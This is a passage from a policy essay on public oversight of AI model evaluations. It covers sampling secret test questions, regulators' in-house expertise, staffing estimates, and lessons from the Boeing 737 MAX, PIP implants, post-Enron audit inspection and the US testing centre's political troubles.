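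Accredited researchers can find faults in a test that don't appear in its summary. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, provided the researchers are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Researchers checking a test would need to see only a sample of its questions. If 5% of 1,000 questions are faulty, a researcher who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty question (1 − 0.95^60), and the other 940 stay secret. The researchers must be free to publish the conclusion that a test is unsound, even if they cannot quote the questions. A body other than the AI Office should choose them.

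The regulator can also publish questions once it has retired them, so that outsiders can judge its past work. It does not need to keep the acceptable level of risk secret. It can announce that it will accept an increase of at most 0.4 points without revealing any questions, and citizens are as qualified as virologists to dispute that number. It may still want to hide the exact pass mark, because a company that knew the mark could train a model to score just below it.

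## What a regulator must be able to do itself

Officials who decide how much risk to accept must also be able to recognise a test that measures the risk badly. A government that hires outside experts because it has few of its own still needs some to choose among bidders, direct the winner and check the work. Judging a test takes fewer people than building one. Britain's nuclear regulator expects power-station operators to be "intelligent customers", with enough staff of their own to specify, supervise and technically review the work they buy. An AI regulator needs similar expertise on its own staff.

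### The minimum functions

| Function | What officials must do | What they can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Choose the harm, the acceptable risk and the decision that the test should inform | Risk models, scenarios and several possible thresholds |
| Judge the method | Tell a weak test from a strong one, before and after it runs | A second opinion from a rival group |
| Repeat a sample of tests | Choose the sample and run it without the contractor's help | Computing, and specialists for the hardest tests |
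| Compel access | Order the company to provide the model and documents | Advice on what to ask for |
| Decide | Accept or reject the findings and give reasons | An analysis of the options |
| Act on the result | Restrict the model, fine the company or require a fix | Technical checks that the fix works |

A public body has to compel access, make decisions and act on them itself, because no contractor can supply legal power. It can buy much, but not all, of the work of framing the question, designing the method and repeating the tests. An official who asks whether a model is "safe for biology" will probably receive whatever test the contractor already has. A better question is whether the model, with its safeguards bypassed, lets more than 30% of untrained people complete a specific stand-in task.

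A regulator can also pay a rival group to criticise the contractor's method. But if the two groups disagree, someone on the regulator's staff has to work out which is right, because hiring another group only postpones that decision.

Officials do not need to repeat every test. If a contractor evaluates twelve models in a year and gets three badly wrong, officials who rerun three evaluations at random have a 62% chance of catching at least one of those three. Rerunning the same code exposes mistakes in execution and reporting but not in design, so officials should change the method for part of the sample, for example by giving the model more time or better tools.

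The EU AI Office's evaluation unit is probably large enough for this. Assigning two officials to each of the six testing contracts would use 12 of its 36 staff, leaving 24 to rerun tests, draft demands for information and prepare cases. Testing every important model in-house would take far more people.

### Nine oversight regimes compared

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated how many. They compared nine regimes for checking companies in high-risk industries. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

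Public bodies did more of this work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risk was uncertain, where companies' claims were costly to verify and where auditors handled sensitive information. They also did more in industries with few companies. Advanced AI fits most of this description, although the researchers treat the scale of possible harm as an open question.

They therefore recommend that public bodies or their appointed experts take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, including tests for national security risks and tests that examine a model's inner workings or add extensive tools to it. Private auditors could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run simple tests through the ordinary user interface, as long as a public body accredits them and enforces quality standards. This would limit private auditors to routine work with established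 methods, where the case for using them is strongest.

The researchers estimated public staffing for seven of the regimes and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

| Regime | Public staff in the US | Scaled to AI | Share of technical specialists | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
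| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | If there is suspicion |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | If there is suspicion |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff. They call the figures rough approximations, and the scaling is fragile because the highest estimate comes from just 36 nuclear officials (rounded to 40 in the table) who oversee a market of only about half a billion dollars.

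Their estimates for single tests are more useful. A governance audit takes a few people several weeks, and an automated benchmark takes one to three people a week. If the risks prove serious, they expect each of four harder kinds of test to take 10 to 100 people a month: expert red teaming, deeper tests of abilities and tendencies, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. One model would then need 40 to 400 person-months. A regulator that tested six models a year would need 20 to 200 full-time staff for these tests alone, and all six EU testing contracts together can pay for about 20.

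Governments have since followed parts of this advice. The European Commission can now demand a model's source code and weights, the deep access the researchers wanted for public bodies. Britain has more than 100 technical staff. Illinois has made private audits compulsory but has not set up the accreditation that should accompany them. The AI industry has far outgrown $25 billion, so scaling staff numbers by revenue would now give implausibly high estimates. The number of important new models is a better guide to the workload. AI agents can do some of the engineering that the 2024 estimates assigned to people, but they cannot replace the volunteers in an uplift study. Stein and colleagues kept the figure of hundreds of employees when they revised the paper in August 2025.

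The comparison describes how governments divide the work, but it does not establish which division works best because it did not measure whether any of the regimes was effective. Aviation had the most public staff of the seven, and its regulator still missed a fatal design flaw.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Under the arrangement in force since 2009, Boeing selected these employees, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office with roughly 45 staff supervised about 1,500 of them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

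The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS originally acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, based on a single sensor's reading. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. A Boeing pilot had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

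The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It warned pilots but kept the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

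Delegation therefore explains only part of the disaster. The FAA also failed to pass a critical change on to the staff who needed to assess it, and it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash, even though its own estimate of the risk was frightening. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* says that Boeing had lobbied for decades to certify its own work and that the FAA depended increasingly on manufacturers' fees. The point about fees is misleading, because the agency gets most of its money from ticket and fuel taxes and the general budget.

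In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the company employees to whom it delegates certification work. Before the FAA delegates work on a new critical system, it must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react to that system. An AI regulator could similarly require companies to report any change that gives a tested model new tools or wider permissions, and could then decide which tests to repeat.

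The comparison with AI fails mainly because the FAA's delegates were Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. A nonprofit such as FAR.AI or METR may want to keep a company's goodwill, but the company does not pay its salaries or decide its promotions. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's own safety team, whose assessments the AI Office receives under the code of practice. The FAA also had more authority than any AI regulator, because no airliner may carry passengers without its approval, whereas companies can usually release a model without anyone's approval.

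### The certification of PIP breast implants

European certification of medical devices resembles California's plan for AI verifiers more closely. A manufacturer of high-risk devices hires and pays a private certifier that a national authority has approved. The French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which checked its quality system and design documents. The documents described an approved medical silicone gel, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

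TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always announced its visits, which let PIP's staff hide the evidence beforehand. The certifier never examined the implants or the company's business records, although the purchase records could have shown that PIP bought too little of the approved gel. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

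In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, and a certifier that made few checks would rarely find such evidence. A new EU regulation that year required certifiers to make a surprise inspection at least once every five years and to test samples.

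The implant maker PIP committed fraud, but nothing suggests that the main AI companies have submitted false models for testing. Chemists can also cut open an implant and identify the gel, whereas no laboratory test reliably reveals everything a model can do. AI regulators have an easier job in one respect, because they can open an ordinary customer account without telling the company and compare the public model with the version it submitted. For unreleased models, a regulator needs surprise access to the company's own systems.

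### Public inspection of auditors after Enron

American accountants used to check one another's work. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a rival firm, Deloitte, had reviewed Andersen's procedures and found them sound. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board registers auditors, sets standards, reads the working papers behind a sample of audits and can punish firms. It inspects the largest firms every year. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work, so an audit firm cannot reduce the board's income by objecting to an inspection. Congress also banned auditors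 from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

In 2023 the inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They choose many audits because they are risky, so the overall rate is probably lower. Even so, company-paid auditors still need continuing public inspection.

Inspecting private auditors costs more than Stein and colleagues' table suggests. For accounting, the table counts only two SEC officials, who help appoint the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approve its budget. It leaves out the more than 800 staff of the board itself, which inspects audit firms, presumably because the board is formally private. A government that moves AI testing to private auditors may therefore save less than it expects.

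AI has no comparable auditing standards. The accounting board can compare thousands of similar audits, whereas an AI inspector would see only a handful of leading developers, each with its own systems. California could still inspect working papers, as the board does, without waiting for mature standards. SB 813 makes verifiers report on their methods, but officials would learn more from reading the records behind a few assessments.

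### Political pressure on the US centre

A government that employs its own testers avoids depending on contractors, but this does not protect the testers from the government. CAISI, the US centre for testing AI, had trouble keeping a director in 2026. One director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has been its acting head since then.

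The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

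The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions but replied with a general statement about President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks he had commissioned, and continued American leadership. A White House official had given a more practical explanation in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Three senior officials were to move and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited those two men to help manage the centre.

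Better coordination is a legitimate aim, and the centre already belonged to a department whose head answers to the president. Neither report identified a case in which the White House had changed a finding. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, and outsiders cannot look for altered findings if the centre publishes nothing.

Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, with redactions for security, and to keep a record of any request to change the summary. That would probably protect the centre's work better than a fixed term for its director, since the Supreme Court has weakened Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. An outside nonprofit that tests the same model and controls its own publications can also release a result that a government would prefer to keep quiet.

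### Testing bodies that cannot act

Even independent and skilled officials achieve little if companies can ignore them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 19 countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, but only six were in binding law. Just two of the six impose evaluation on the developer of a model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. (The study's abstract overlooks the Korean provision and says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.)

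Governments have done more to set up testing bodies than to require companies to be tested. Thirty provisions assign evaluation to a national authority, and 23 set up institutes, testing programmes and similar structures without requiring anyone to be tested. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU AI Office can act on what it finds.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that capacity is growing faster than duties. Their data show a clear gap between testing and legal power, but they cover a single period and so cannot measure growth directly. The data also record powers on paper, not staff or budgets, so an institute that exists mainly in a strategy document counts as much as Britain's.

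The power to require testing and order fixes matters most when a company expects a bad result. Britain's AI Security Institute may be better at finding dangerous capabilities than anyone at the EU's AI Office, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. If it finds a danger, it can warn the company, ministers and the public, but it cannot order a fix. A warning may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation, but a government should not rely on one for the company most likely to refuse.

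A government can gain some influence without a new AI law. Japan requires companies that supply generative AI to its ministries to pass checks before release and again after a major update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. These methods work because the supplier wants a contract or the bank already answers to a supervisor. They seldom reach the developer of the underlying model, though a large government customer could require access for its testers as a condition of sale.

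### Building, buying and sharing capacity

A regulator does not have to choose one source of expertise for everything.

| Source | Cost | Speed | Independence | Knowledge that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a permanent team | High, and continues in quiet months | Slow to recruit, then available at once | Strong towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Most of it, if staff stay |
| Buy work under contract | High per day, but only when needed | Slow to tender, faster under a standing agreement | Depends on the contractor's other clients and sources of access | Little, unless officials take part and can reuse the tools |
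| Borrow experts or convene a panel | Low for the regulator | Usually quick | Depends on employers and donors | Leaves with the experts unless they train officials |
| Share with other governments | Divided among partners | Slow to agree, then fairly quick | Less exposed to one government, but dependent on partners | Shared tools and records remain |

Whether a regulator should hire a specialist or use a contractor depends partly on how often it needs the skill. If a permanent specialist costs €150,000 a year and a contractor charges €1,200 a day, hiring is cheaper above 125 days of work a year. A regulator that needs someone every week to judge test methods should employ that person, but it should probably contract a radiological weapons expert it needs for six weeks. This calculation slightly understates the case for hiring, because permanent staff also remember why earlier tests failed.

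Standing agreements can help a regulator buy outside expertise faster. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies whom a public body could call on when several new models appear at once. The regulator would check their skills and conflicts of interest in advance, so it could appoint them in days.

Borrowing experts is cheap, but von Knebel warns that it can deepen a regulator's dependence on outsiders if the regulator does not build its own expertise. The same applies to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision and relaxed rules. Officials learn by watching, but a sandbox can cost a six-figure sum or more, may favour participating companies and often ends before the regulator has absorbed the lessons. Von Knebel also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry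 in their final year in office. Other studies found that companies prefer to hire tough regulators, so the prospect of an industry job does not always encourage leniency. A regulator can retain more of what borrowed experts know when they leave by pairing each one with a permanent official and having the official run the last test alone.

Regulators can share computing more easily than judgement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that a government with substantial public computing can support independent testing directly, while one that depends on imported hardware and foreign cloud providers faces different constraints. Small countries could jointly pay for secure computers, test software and a laboratory for uplift studies, while each keeps a few people of its own who understand the results. Inspect, the British institute's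 free testing software, already makes part of this possible.

Sharing works less well for secret weapons information and for access to unreleased models. Britain briefly lost such access at the White House's request. A country that relies on a partner's tests should therefore agree with the partner in advance to receive the underlying records as well as the conclusion, and should rerun some of the tests on the released model.
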